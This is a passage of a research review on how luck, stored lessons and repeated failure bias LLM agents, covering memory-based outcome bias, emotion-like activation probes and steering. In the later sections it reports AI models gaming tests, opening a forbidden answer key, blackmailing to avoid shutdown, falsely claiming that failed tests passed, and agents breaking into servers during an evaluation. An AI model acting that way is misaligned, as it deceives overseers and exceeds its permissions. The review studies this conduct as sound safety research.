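Models can also overreact to the latest outcome. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash four tasks of 100 choices each and showed them the payoffs of both options after each choice. In one task, a safe option always paid 0, while a risky one paid 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise. The risky option lost a tenth of a point on average, but the models chose it 74% to 90% of the time, compared with 71% for people.

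Right after a 10-point loss, the models mostly avoided the risky option, but the effect was almost gone one trial later. Across the four tasks, 78% to 91% of their choices matched the rule of picking whichever option did better last time, compared with 67% for people. Even when every prompt listed the full history, the models didn't reliably use the averages. This is history-driven bias, since they gave one result far more weight than it deserved. But the effect fades much too quickly to be a mood, so an unlucky week would hardly matter if the last day had gone well.

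Some models stick with a choice through losses while others follow the latest result, probably in part because the experiments gave them different feedback. In the rigidity experiment, a model was shown only the payoff from its own choice, whereas Horowitz and Plonsky also showed the payoff from the option it had not chosen. The models differed too, so this explanation needs a direct test. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) suggests that one model could have both tendencies. When Llama 3.1 70B played a repeated game, its opponent's first and last moves were the easiest to decode from its activations, and the middle moves were the hardest.

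Models do not always favour good news. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared five models with 120 people on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which two decks pay well at first but lose money over time. All five models did better than the people, and four reacted more strongly to penalties. The group included two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

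More reasoning seems to help models weigh old and new evidence evenly. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then tries to name the 90% button. A fitted number, β, describes how the player weighs the evidence. If β is zero, every round counts equally. If it is positive, recent rounds count more, as with a decay factor of e^(−β), and if it is negative, early rounds count more.

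Extended reasoning usually moved β closer to zero. In one game, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then button A. The activations of gpt-oss-20b stayed close to the pattern for C when it reasoned little, but settled on the pattern for A by round 14 when it reasoned more. The contract experiment turned reasoning off so that models couldn't solve a task before estimating their chances, so its results may understate what current models can learn from a record of failures. However, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that more reasoning had almost no effect on how much agents overestimated their own results, while giving them more information about the task helped.

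The button game has no wins or losses along the way, so it can't show whether reasoning also makes models respond more evenly to good and bad news. But it shows that models are worse at gathering evidence than at interpreting it. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss in success rate from poor interpretation by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0. More reasoning may therefore do little to make an agent retry a supplier or a kind of job that it has wrongly given up on.

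## Lessons that agents write into memory after good or bad luck

An agent can also give up on a good tool because of a note it wrote itself. Many agents now review each finished run and save a lesson for later ones. If a sound decision fails by chance, the agent may save a warning against a decision it ought to repeat. This would be *outcome bias*, judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey documented it in people in 1988, and Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck*, the experiment with two tools of known reliability, tested for it in language models.

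### How a finished run becomes a lesson

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method for writing lessons into memory. An agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a language model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The agent reads the reflection before trying the same task again, and keeps only the last one to three reflections. An agent using this method completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, written reflections raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than showing the model its last attempt. Since an interpretation of an attempt can help more than the record alone, a wrong interpretation could also do more harm.

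Developers still use the method. The agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) writes a reflection only after an action that earns no reward, so its long-term memory holds no interpretations of successes.

Reflexion's lessons help an agent retry one task. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, save lessons for use in other tasks:

1. The agent searches its memory for lessons from similar tasks and adds them to its instructions.
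2. After the run, a language model judges whether it succeeded or failed, without seeing the correct answer.
3. After a success, the model extracts strategies that worked. After a failure, it follows a different instruction and has to explain why the run failed and how to prevent this in future.
4. The agent saves each lesson with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. It deletes nothing.

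On a set of online shopping tasks, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. The judge in step 2 was right only 72.7% of the time, but results were similar with simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate.

A more accurate judge wouldn't prevent outcome bias, though, because it would correctly label a sound decision that failed by chance as a failure, and the model would then have to explain what went wrong.

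### One task, step by step

In one of Nakayashiki's 256 tasks, an agent makes a backup with one of two tools, given the invented names Ellery and Aldous. Ellery succeeded in 309 of its last 365 runs and Aldous in 196 of 365. Failures are independent, according to the log. If Ellery failed once more, its expected success rate would be 310/368, or about 84%, by the simple Bayesian estimate used earlier, compared with 54% for Aldous.

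In the previous run, which Nakayashiki scripted, an agent reads the log, picks Ellery because it is more reliable, gets a temporary error and has no chance to retry. Nakayashiki gave this run to Qwen 3.8 Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a slightly adapted version of ReasoningBank's failure instruction. The model wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should try the other immediately, in the same run.

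That's sensible advice for a run still in progress. A fresh session of Qwen then received the full log, the result of the previous run and this lesson, and had to choose which tool to call first in a new run. It chose Aldous, explaining that Ellery had just failed and that the stored guidance was to fall back to the other tool. When Nakayashiki kept the evidence but replaced the lesson with an irrelevant note, Qwen chose Ellery, correctly explaining that the earlier failure had no bearing on the new run and that Ellery had a much better record.

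### The comparison across all the tasks

Each task had four scripted previous runs, in which the agent chose the better or the worse tool and then succeeded or failed. Eleven models from eight companies wrote lessons from these runs. Fresh sessions of the same models then saw only one memory item each: the lesson from the previous run, a lesson from the same choice with the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or a bare order to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki published the plan and code before running the experiment and collected 90,084 valid answers.

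These are the average rates at which the models chose the worse tool after a previous run with the better one:

| Previous run | With the lesson from that run | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The main measure is a *difference-in-differences*. It first takes the effect of a failure on sessions that read a lesson, then subtracts the effect of a failure on sessions that read an irrelevant note:

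(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The subtraction removes the direct effect of reading about the failure, which was only 0.3 points. The 95% interval for the result is 9.7 to 12.6 points.

This covers all three links of a mood-like effect: the lesson is a state produced by past outcomes, it changed the choice, and it contained no observation that the reader lacked. However, the readers knew only that their notes came from earlier runs of the task, so a session could reasonably have assumed that the lesson drew on experience missing from the log. Its choice would then be defensible, but the agent as a whole would still have counted one failure twice.

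The failure lessons mattered only when the session had also just read about a failure. When Nakayashiki showed the same lessons to sessions whose previous run had succeeded with the better tool, those sessions chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. A low mood would presumably have affected them too.

The effect was 4.2 points in tasks whose logs included a statement that failures were independent, and 18.1 points in the rest. The 4.2 points are clearly bias. In the other tasks, suspecting a lasting outage could justify a switch. Given Ellery's and Aldous's records, the agent would have to start out believing that such an outage was about 8% likely, by the same calculation as before. For some other pairs of tools in the study, about 2% would be enough.

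But the prompts described both tools as operational that day, and models that read an irrelevant note almost never switched, so this suspicion evidently came from reading the lesson.

### Lucky successes

After the worse tool succeeded by luck, the models chose it again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The difference-in-differences was 0.2 points, small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro was a partial exception, repeating the worse choice in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none with an irrelevant note.

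The asymmetry may come from the instructions, which require the model to propose a way to prevent the next failure even if there was nothing to fix. A model that praised the worse tool after a lucky success would also be contradicting hundreds of logged runs. The scripts may also have contributed, because the agent gave a reason when it picked the better tool but none when it picked the worse one, so the lucky run contained no argument to repeat.

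### Differences between models and two attempted fixes

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instruction for writing lessons. The first added three sentences, asking the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. The second used the same instruction after successes and failures, and invited the model to write that nothing needed to change. This table gives the share of runs in which each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one:

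| Model | Original instruction | Three added sentences | Same instruction for both outcomes | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
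| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The difference-in-differences estimate was 35.2 points for Qwen and zero for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Opus wrote that one chance failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the better tool.

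The added sentences clearly helped only three of the six most affected models (Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek). Using the same instruction for both outcomes helped all six except Mistral. This removed the separate failure instruction and also gave the models the option to change nothing, so Nakayashiki can't tell which change helped.

One of Mistral's lessons suggests why the added sentences could fail. It advised switching tools immediately after an error, "even if the first tool has higher historical reliability", without criticising the original decision. The next session applied this recovery step to its first choice. Qwen made the same mistake with the backup. Asking a model to judge decisions fairly when it writes a lesson may do little to stop a later session from applying good advice at the wrong time.

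A lesson can also favor the worse tool without naming it. Opus named the worse tool in about two-thirds of its failure lessons but never chose it. Grok never named it in its failure lessons, but in one it called the historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check", which undermines the evidence for the better tool.

Kimi K3 never obeyed the bare order to use the worse tool, and Grok obeyed it in only 4 of 1,024 answers, but both were still swayed by their own lessons. Because each model read only its own lessons, these results don't show whether Qwen writes worse lessons than Opus or is just more easily swayed. Nakayashiki would need to swap lessons between models to find out.

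Both fixes also need a test in which the tool stays broken. Every failure in the experiment was temporary, so a model that learned nothing from failures would have scored perfectly. In real work, the same model might keep calling a broken tool.

### From one lesson to many

The experiment measured a choice between two tools, one better than the other, so it doesn't show whether bad luck makes an agent take less risk or stake less money. It also tested only one lesson, read once. If an agent kept only its latest lesson and always had the log, the harm would probably be small. If Qwen used Ellery, which fails about 15% of the time, and switched after 39% of failures, it would switch after about 6% of its runs. Most of these mistakes would last for one run, because in the experiment Qwen returned to the better tool almost every time after a run with the worse one, whatever the outcome.

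But ReasoningBank keeps old lessons, and many agents have no reliable log to check them against. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents as their memory filled with records of their own work. They found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually closely resembled the stored output, including its mistakes. If the agent saved the new output, it could repeat those mistakes in later tasks.

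One of their agents answered questions about health records by writing code. It began with 100 stored examples and worked through 2,392 questions:

| What the agent saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% |
| Everything | 13.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% |
| Work that matched the correct answer | 38.9% |

Agents that saved everything to memory did worse than agents that saved nothing. The best policy for choosing what to save required the correct answers, which a working agent rarely has. Even this policy can't detect a lucky success, because a correct answer passes the check even when the method was bad.

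*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that saved an unreliable method as a lesson after it happened to work. The agents, which ran on GPT-5-mini and used ReasoningBank, had to find the distance between two places on a map website. When the website failed to load, an agent sometimes used the haversine formula instead, which gives the shortest distance over the Earth's surface and ignores roads. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, and the agent then saved the method to memory. Whether this happened varied by chance between runs. The earlier the formula entered the memory, the more often the agent used it later.

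Here, unlike in Nakayashiki's experiment, a lucky success had a lasting effect. This is probably because the map agent had no log of hundreds of runs showing how rarely its fallback worked. An agent may therefore be more easily misled by good luck when it has just found a new method than when it is choosing between familiar ones.

False failures also produced bad lessons. A user of a shopping website asked for something to relieve teeth grinding. The agent recommended seeing a dentist, but the expected answer was a product such as a mouth guard, so the scoring program marked the recommendation wrong. The agent then wrote a lesson about gathering details from patients before giving medical guidance, which is useless for shopping.

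Ye and colleagues ran each experiment three times with the same settings, testing both ReasoningBank and a method that saves only successful workflows. Adding a memory increased the spread of results between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one set of programming-site tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 percentage points with ReasoningBank. Three runs are too few to measure the spread in any one comparison well, but the overall pattern is consistent with early chance events shaping later work.

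The order of tasks mattered too. In the usual order, mostly from easy to hard, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points on average, a gain that could be due to chance. In shuffled orders, the agent did 4.5 points worse than one with no memory. This is path dependence, but luck may not be the cause, since easier tasks may be better to learn from first.

### Why wrong memories can multiply

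The scores in an agent's memory can also be too high. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The checks differed somewhat between models, so these figures are not a fair ranking.

They then studied an agent that wrote database queries, graded them itself and saw its most similar past queries, with their grades, before each new question. They describe the loop with a simple model. Let p be the share of wrong answers among the memories that the agent trusts. Its error rate on new questions is:

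e = 0.32 + 0.38p

With a clean memory, the agent gets 32% of questions wrong, and wrong memories raise this rate. It then approves 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. The share of wrong answers among the newly trusted memories is:

0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e))

Starting from a clean memory, the predicted share is 28%. These memories then cause more errors, which raises the share to 39% in the next round and 43% in the one after, until it levels off at about 45%. The share in the actual agent's memory was 42%, much closer to 45% than to the 28% expected without the loop. When Asadolahi and colleagues lowered the grades of suspicious memories, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%, which is good evidence that the inflated grades had been causing errors.

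In this loop, past mistakes cause new ones, while the agent's grading stays equally generous throughout. In Eldar and Niv's model, by contrast, mood changes how the next outcome seems. The equations also imply that the effect of early luck fades. Copies that start with clean or bad memories both end up at 45% if new memories replace the old ones. An agent that never deletes anything would converge more slowly.

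### Memories carried into unrelated tasks

The lessons so far were about the kind of work in which the agent learned them. A mood would also affect other kinds of decisions, as when a quiz result changes whether someone accepts a physical challenge. In *Shachi*, Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent's memories can also affect its behavior in unrelated tasks. They put GPT-4o-mini agents through simulations of an economy and a social media site, then tested them for 30 cognitive biases without clearing their memories.

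In the economic simulation, 100 agents decided how much to work and spend over 240 simulated months. Afterwards, they showed a stronger *endowment effect*, the tendency to value something more because one owns it, than agents without memories. They also showed less loss aversion and less *survivorship bias*, the tendency to judge by successes while overlooking failures that are no longer visible. Memories of social media instead strengthened the agents' preference for immediate rewards and for members of their own group.

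Kuroki and colleagues suggest that repeated gains and losses made the agents less sensitive to losing. This is possible, but they ran the test only three times. It is also odd that loss aversion fell while the endowment effect rose, since economists often explain the endowment effect by loss aversion. The long record of an economy might have changed the answers simply by filling the context with talk of money.

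More importantly, they compared agents with memories to agents without them, rather than lucky agents to unlucky ones. The result shows that a history can affect answers in an unrelated task, but not that good or bad outcomes caused the change. A more direct test would compare equally skilled simulated workers who ended up rich or poor by chance, and check whether their loss aversion still differed on questions unrelated to their savings.

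## Repeated failure, internal distress signals and rule-breaking

An agent can also fail many times within a single task, with every failed attempt still in its context. In 2026, several groups measured what happens inside a model as these failures accumulate and whether the model then becomes more likely to break rules.

### Signals that rise as attempts fail

Sofroniew and colleagues built *emotion vectors* for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters with a given emotion, averaged its activations on those stories to find a direction for that emotion, and removed patterns common in neutral dialogue. They could then measure how strongly the model represents desperation at a given moment by how far its activations point in the "desperate" direction. A strong representation doesn't necessarily mean that the model itself is desperate.

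On a coding task that no honest program could pass, the desperation reading rose as attempts failed. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering the model along the same direction raised the rate of *reward hacking* (here, passing the tests without doing the task) from 5% to 70%. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown by blackmailing someone, the blackmail rate rose from 22% to 72%.

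Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent neural activity that holds an emotional state, so removing the failures from the context should remove the rise in distress signals.

Anthropic describes two similar runs in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. In one, the model tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The desperation reading climbed during the failed attempts, dropped when the model settled for a trivial case, and spiked again when it doubted that this would work. The final proof was wrong. In the other run, a tool returned no output 847 times in a row. The frustration reading peaked early, while the desperation reading rose slowly as the model tried stranger and stranger workarounds, including one with the code comment "# This is getting desperate". These are two selected transcripts, so they don't show how often a rise in these readings leads to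 a shortcut.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared many runs, mainly of Qwen3.6-27B. They built a direction for *task badness* from stories about everyday jobs, such as tuning an old piano, going either badly or well. The stories contained no cheating, and the instructions for writing them ruled out emotional words. To check the direction, they told the model how many times its fix had failed and how many seconds the test had taken. The reading rose with the number of failures, levelling off at about ten, but showed no comparable rise with the number of seconds.

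They then gave Qwen coding tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by tampering with them. In the ten turns before Qwen first tampered, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. After Qwen cheated, task badness fell to 0.8%, close to its level on solvable tasks, while it stayed at 5.6% in runs that kept failing honestly. But there was no particular level at which Qwen cheated, since 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

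Qwen cheated 97% of the time on one task. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues reduced the rate to 39% by subtracting the task-badness direction from the model's activations, scaled to a quarter of their size. Subtracting the desperation direction reduced the rate to 64%. Subtracting a random direction had no effect, but subtracting the nostalgia direction reduced the rate to 83%, so some of the reduction may have little to do with failure.

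At this dose Qwen still recognised that the tests contradicted each other, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. The dose therefore changed its willingness to cheat without changing its belief about the task. Eldar and Niv's wheel of fortune had a similar effect on some people.

The researchers also split the direction into a part that overlaps with emotion directions and a remainder. Subtracting only the emotional part cut cheating to 33%, while subtracting only the remainder cut it to 70%. This bears on whether an agent is learning from failure or being biased by it. After ten failures, an agent has good reason to think that a task is impossible, and it should say so. The remainder is more closely tied to that information, but it had less effect on cheating than the part that resembles distress. The split isn't clean, though, because the remainder may also contain unrelated material.

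At twice the steering strength, Qwen stopped cheating altogether, but in 13 of 20 episodes it repeatedly reported that a test had passed when the output showed that it had failed.

The steering doses were also about ten times larger than the natural rise. On a second task, where Qwen normally cheated 41% of the time, adding a steering vector one-eighth the size of the activations raised the rate to 75%. If the effect is proportional, the natural rise, which is 2.3% of the activations' size, would add only about 6 percentage points. The real effect could be larger because the researchers steered at only one layer.

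Results also varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the reading was no higher in runs that cheated than in runs that failed honestly. In Gemma-4-31B, steering changed the rate of test tampering but had no effect on a business task whose instructions didn't make clear whether the model could open a competitor's file.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues speculate that pressure of this kind might help explain the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a very difficult cybersecurity evaluation. In their survey of the evidence, Jhaveri and colleagues list the investigation of that incident as showing distressed language but no effect on behaviour.

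### Gemma under repeated rejection

At least some models can produce distressed language even when the task is solvable. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models a mix of unsolvable number puzzles, simple questions and ordinary user requests, and rejected every answer. Another model scored the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10.

Over eight turns of an unsolvable puzzle, the average negative-emotion score of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 to 5.5. More than 70% of its eight-turn runs scored at least 5, which counts as strong negative emotion, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. The problem therefore appears limited to certain models, and it seems to come from the later stages of training. The pretrained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress, but further training increased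 it in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo.

In a control condition, the researchers replaced the rejections with neutral replies such as "Okay" and "Continue". Gemma's frustration then stayed flat, at about 1.7 on the puzzles and 0.2 on ordinary requests, so being stuck for many turns wasn't enough to raise it.

Soligo and colleagues nearly eliminated the behaviour by training Gemma to prefer calm replies over frustrated ones. They used 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated reply to the same puzzle. Across all the evaluations, the share of replies scoring at least 5 fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the model did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning. Training it to imitate calm replies didn't work, and one version of that training slightly increased its distress.

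Soligo and colleagues tested whether the training had only taught Gemma to hide its frustration. They found that signals associated with negative emotion words were also weaker in the network's middle layers. But when they started the trained model partway through a very frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations still scored at least 5. The training made Gemma much less likely to enter a spiral, but did not reliably stop one already in the text.

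This study measured language, so it supports only the first of the three links needed for a mood-like effect. There were a few signs of an effect beyond language, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes writing that it would stop responding to messages that only told it that it was wrong.

### From rejection to a forbidden answer key

Jhaveri and colleagues then tested whether rejected models act differently. They define *functional welfare* as the welfare-like behaviours and dispositions that vary with a model's representation of how well it is doing relative to its goals. Functional welfare is close to an outcome-history state.

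They first measured frustration in Gemma 3 27B, in four kinds of conversation with 12 scenarios each. Every scenario had a matched control with the same task and number of turns but nothing frustrating. A judge model scored the last reply of each conversation from 0 to 10:

| Conversation | Rejections | Frustration | Matched control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.83 | 3.08 | +2.75 |
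| Ordinary requests | 4 | 4.58 | 0.33 | +4.25 |
| A critic who keeps changing the demands | 7 | 3.17 | 1.00 | +2.17 |
| A user in crisis | 0 | 0.58 | 0.00 | +0.58 |

If there were one underlying state, different ways of measuring it should agree, but they agreed only roughly. The judge's scores, the frustration probe and a direction meant to track how well things are going all changed most on ordinary requests. Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about negative feelings changed most with the critic. The desperation probe changed most with the user in crisis, even though nobody rejected the model's work in that conversation. It may simply have been responding to a desperate person in the text. On the puzzles, which the judge rated as very frustrating, the frustration probe didn't change significantly.

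Jhaveri and colleagues interpret this as a family of related states. That seems fair, but it means calling any one of the measures "mood" could be misleading.

Each conversation ended with an unrelated question about a refrigerator. Gemma's judged frustration had built up turn by turn, but it fell almost to zero in the reply to this question. In the human equation for happiness, even a fairly low decay factor leaves 61% of an outcome's effect after one trial. Gemma's tone recovered far faster than that, but its questionnaire answers stayed more negative after the refrigerator question. An agent's tone could therefore return to normal while another effect of its failures remains.

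The next experiment measured behaviour. In 72 new scenarios, Gemma received up to seven rejections or the same number of neutral replies, and then had a chance to misbehave. Depending on the scenario, it could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, open a forbidden answer key, agree with a false claim, or quit. The researchers ran each scenario three times.

Gemma misbehaved 49% of the time after seven neutral replies and 65% of the time after seven rejections, an increase with a 95% interval of 10.9 to 20.0 percentage points. Almost all of the increase came from Gemma opening the answer key, which it did 38 percentage points more often after rejections. In one run, it wrote that it had "exhausted all logical approaches" and would now use the file-reading tool.

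This is better evidence than the steering results that ordinary failures can change conduct, because nobody altered the model's activations. The probes also helped to predict misbehaviour. An increase of one standard deviation in either the frustration or the desperation probe, measured just before the opportunity to misbehave, was associated with a 0.27 increase in the log-odds of doing so. On these histories, rejection raised the two probes by about 1.2 and 1.4 standard deviations. If the relationship were causal, that would raise the misbehaviour rate from 49% to between 57% and 59%, which is roughly half of the observed increase. How frustrated the model sounded to the judge did not predict misbehaviour.

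But the relationship may not be causal. When Jhaveri and colleagues steered Gemma towards desperation, misbehaviour fell by 4.0 percentage points, and steering by the same amount in a random direction lowered it by 4.2. They steered the model only slightly and call the result weak evidence against a causal role. Large steering effects in other studies don't establish how naturally occurring states affect behaviour. Jhaveri and colleagues describe research on a "pain" direction in which steered models chose to harm the user in 25% to 75% of trials, but conversations that activated the same direction naturally never led to the harmful choice.

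The effect of rejection also did not extend to every task. In a separate test, Gemma was no worse at correcting arithmetic errors after being rejected.

### Giving different models the same history

Several kinds of fine-tuning, or further training, reduced the frustration expressed in Gemma's replies. But a model's earlier replies become part of the conversation it responds to, so a calmer tone early on could by itself lower later frustration scores. To rule this out, Jhaveri and colleagues gave each fine-tuned version the same conversations, word for word, in which the original Gemma had received seven rejections. Any difference in the next reply then had to come from the changed weights.

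They tested five versions. Three were trained on Gemma's own correct solutions to maths problems, rewritten with a calm or neutral commentary. Two of these were also trained to find and fix planted errors (labelled "review" in the table). The fourth was trained to have a joyful character. The fifth was trained on invented documents that present failed attempts as a normal early part of long projects.

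All figures below are percentage-point changes from the original model. The middle column shows how much more the training reduced misbehaviour after rejections than after neutral replies.

| Training | Misbehaviour after seven rejections | Part specific to rejection | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm commentary with review | −18.5 | −3.8 (unclear) | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral commentary with review | −16.3 | +2.0 (unclear) | About the same |
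| Calm commentary, no review | −11.7 | +2.6 (unclear) | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| Joyful character | −29.2 | −12.5 | −5.2 |
| Documents about failure | −39.1 | −18.7 | −22.7 |

All five versions misbehaved less when given identical histories, so the training changed more than their tone. But most of the improvement in the first three was general, since they also behaved better after neutral replies, and rejection still worsened their behavior by about as much as before. Making an agent more honest overall is useful, but it doesn't make the agent less sensitive to its past.

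Only the joyful character and the documents about failure clearly reduced the model's sensitivity to rejection. Rejection had added 15.5 points to the original model's misbehaviour, and these two versions cut that effect by 12.5 and 18.7 points, which is roughly all of it. Error correction also suffered most in these two versions. The joyful model caught 24.5% of planted errors in complete solutions, compared with 40.5% for the original. The model trained on the documents repaired far fewer errors than the original and flagged 21% of correct solutions as needing a fix, about twice the original's rate.

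This may be related to Qwen, under heavy steering, claiming that failed tests had passed, since in both cases a change that made failure matter less also made the model worse at dealing with errors. The calm commentary with review avoided this problem, apparently because it included practice at finding errors. The same commentary without that practice lowered the repair rate. Jhaveri and colleagues tested only one model, and they trained the joyful and document versions only once each, so it's too early to say that the trade-off is unavoidable.

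### Learning, pressure or imitation

The increase from 49% to 65% isn't necessarily history-driven bias, because the two histories give the model different evidence. It can learn from a rejection that its answer was wrong, but it learns nothing from "Okay". After seven rejections, Gemma has good reason to think that an eighth honest attempt will fail too. This change in its beliefs may be sound, though it doesn't justify opening a file it was told not to open.

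The messages also apply pressure directly. In the puzzle conversations, for example, the user tells Gemma that it is still wrong and should think harder. A model might take this as a sign that the user wants a correct answer by almost any means. A researcher could separate the effects of pressure and failure by making equally insistent demands after successes. To separate both from the effect of luck, the researcher could tell the model that a coin toss decides whether each answer is accepted, then compare runs with many rejections to runs with few.

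Another possibility is that the model is imitating its own earlier replies. Language models tend to continue text in the same style, so a model that has apologised wildly three times is likely to do so again. Soligo and colleagues tested this by replacing Gemma's earlier replies with a note that they had been omitted, while leaving the rejections in place. By the fifth turn of the puzzles, about 14% of replies scored at least 5 for frustration, compared with about 80% when the earlier replies were left in. Even then, with the replies removed, average frustration doubled from 1.7 to 3.4. So rejection alone raises frustration, and the model's earlier replies greatly amplify the effect.

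This amplification is the closest parallel here to the feedback in Eldar and Niv's model. A bad outcome changes what the language model writes, which then makes its next reaction worse. But this feedback depends on the visible text, and deleting some of that text largely stops it. Nobody has yet reported testing whether the same deletion changes how often Gemma opens the answer key. If Gemma opened it just as often without seeing its own despairing replies, imitation of their tone would be a poor explanation for the cheating.

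### Why some agents repeat a failed call

A simpler tendency to copy could also make an agent look stubborn or desperate. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) in a simulated office. Each model saw a faulty tool call, such as one missing a required argument, followed by the error message. Gumaan then measured how likely the model was to repeat the call.

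Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards, even though the error message should have lowered it.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that said nothing about success or failure. This splits the change in the log-probability of the failed call into two parts:

total change = effect of having the call in the context + effect of the error message

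In the largest model, the total was 13.91, of which 11.67 came from the presence of the call and 2.24 from the error message. Averaged over the six models in the simulated office, the presence of the call accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message added slightly to the effect there, perhaps because it repeated the names of the tool and the argument. In a second environment, where the models repaired programs, real error messages pushed them away from the faulty code, but far too weakly to offset the copying.

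A second failure of the same call made another repeat even more likely. Rewording the error made almost no difference, and an instruction not to repeat failed calls did not detectably reduce repetition. But replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

Deleting the failed attempt altogether made the model repeat its mistakes more often. In free runs with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the share of failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure rose from 31% to 80%. The model always picked its most likely next word, so when it saw the original context again, it made the same mistake. An agent that samples its words more randomly would be more likely to avoid repeating it.

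Through this mechanism, an agent that retries a broken tool or repeats a bet after a loss is just copying a line from its records, though its behavior could easily be mistaken for a bias about luck, such as excessive optimism or chasing losses. Within each family of models, the effect was weaker in the larger model. Extending the trend to find where the effect would vanish gives anything from 20 to 79 billion parameters, depending on which model is left out, and Gumaan warns against relying on such figures.

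Copying also explains persistence better than it explains rule-breaking. Opening the answer key was a new action, and so was tampering with tests after a series of honest fixes. Mythos Preview also kept inventing new workarounds instead of just entering one command 847 times.

### Whether rule-breaking is risk-taking

None of these studies had a model choose between two options with the same expected value but different spreads of outcomes. They measured cheating, false claims, agreement and quitting, and it isn't obvious whether these behaviours reflect more or less risk-taking. Opening a forbidden file may be risky if someone might notice, but quitting is usually the safe choice, so a combined misbehaviour rate that counts both can't measure risk-taking.

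Even the increase in cheating could occur with no change in attitude to risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accepted answer is worth 10 points. Reading the key always produces the right answer, but there is a 20% chance of being caught, which costs 20 points instead. The expected value of cheating is:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points

Suppose an honest attempt earns 10 points if it succeeds, and cheating is worth between 1 and 6 points on average. An agent that cares only about expected points stays honest if an honest attempt has a 60% chance of success, because the attempt is then worth 6 points. If seven rejections lower that chance to 10%, the honest attempt is worth 1 point, and the agent cheats. It switches because it now thinks honest attempts are less likely to succeed, without any change in its attitude to risk. The scenarios given to Gemma may have been very different,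 as the researchers don't report any penalty or chance of being caught.

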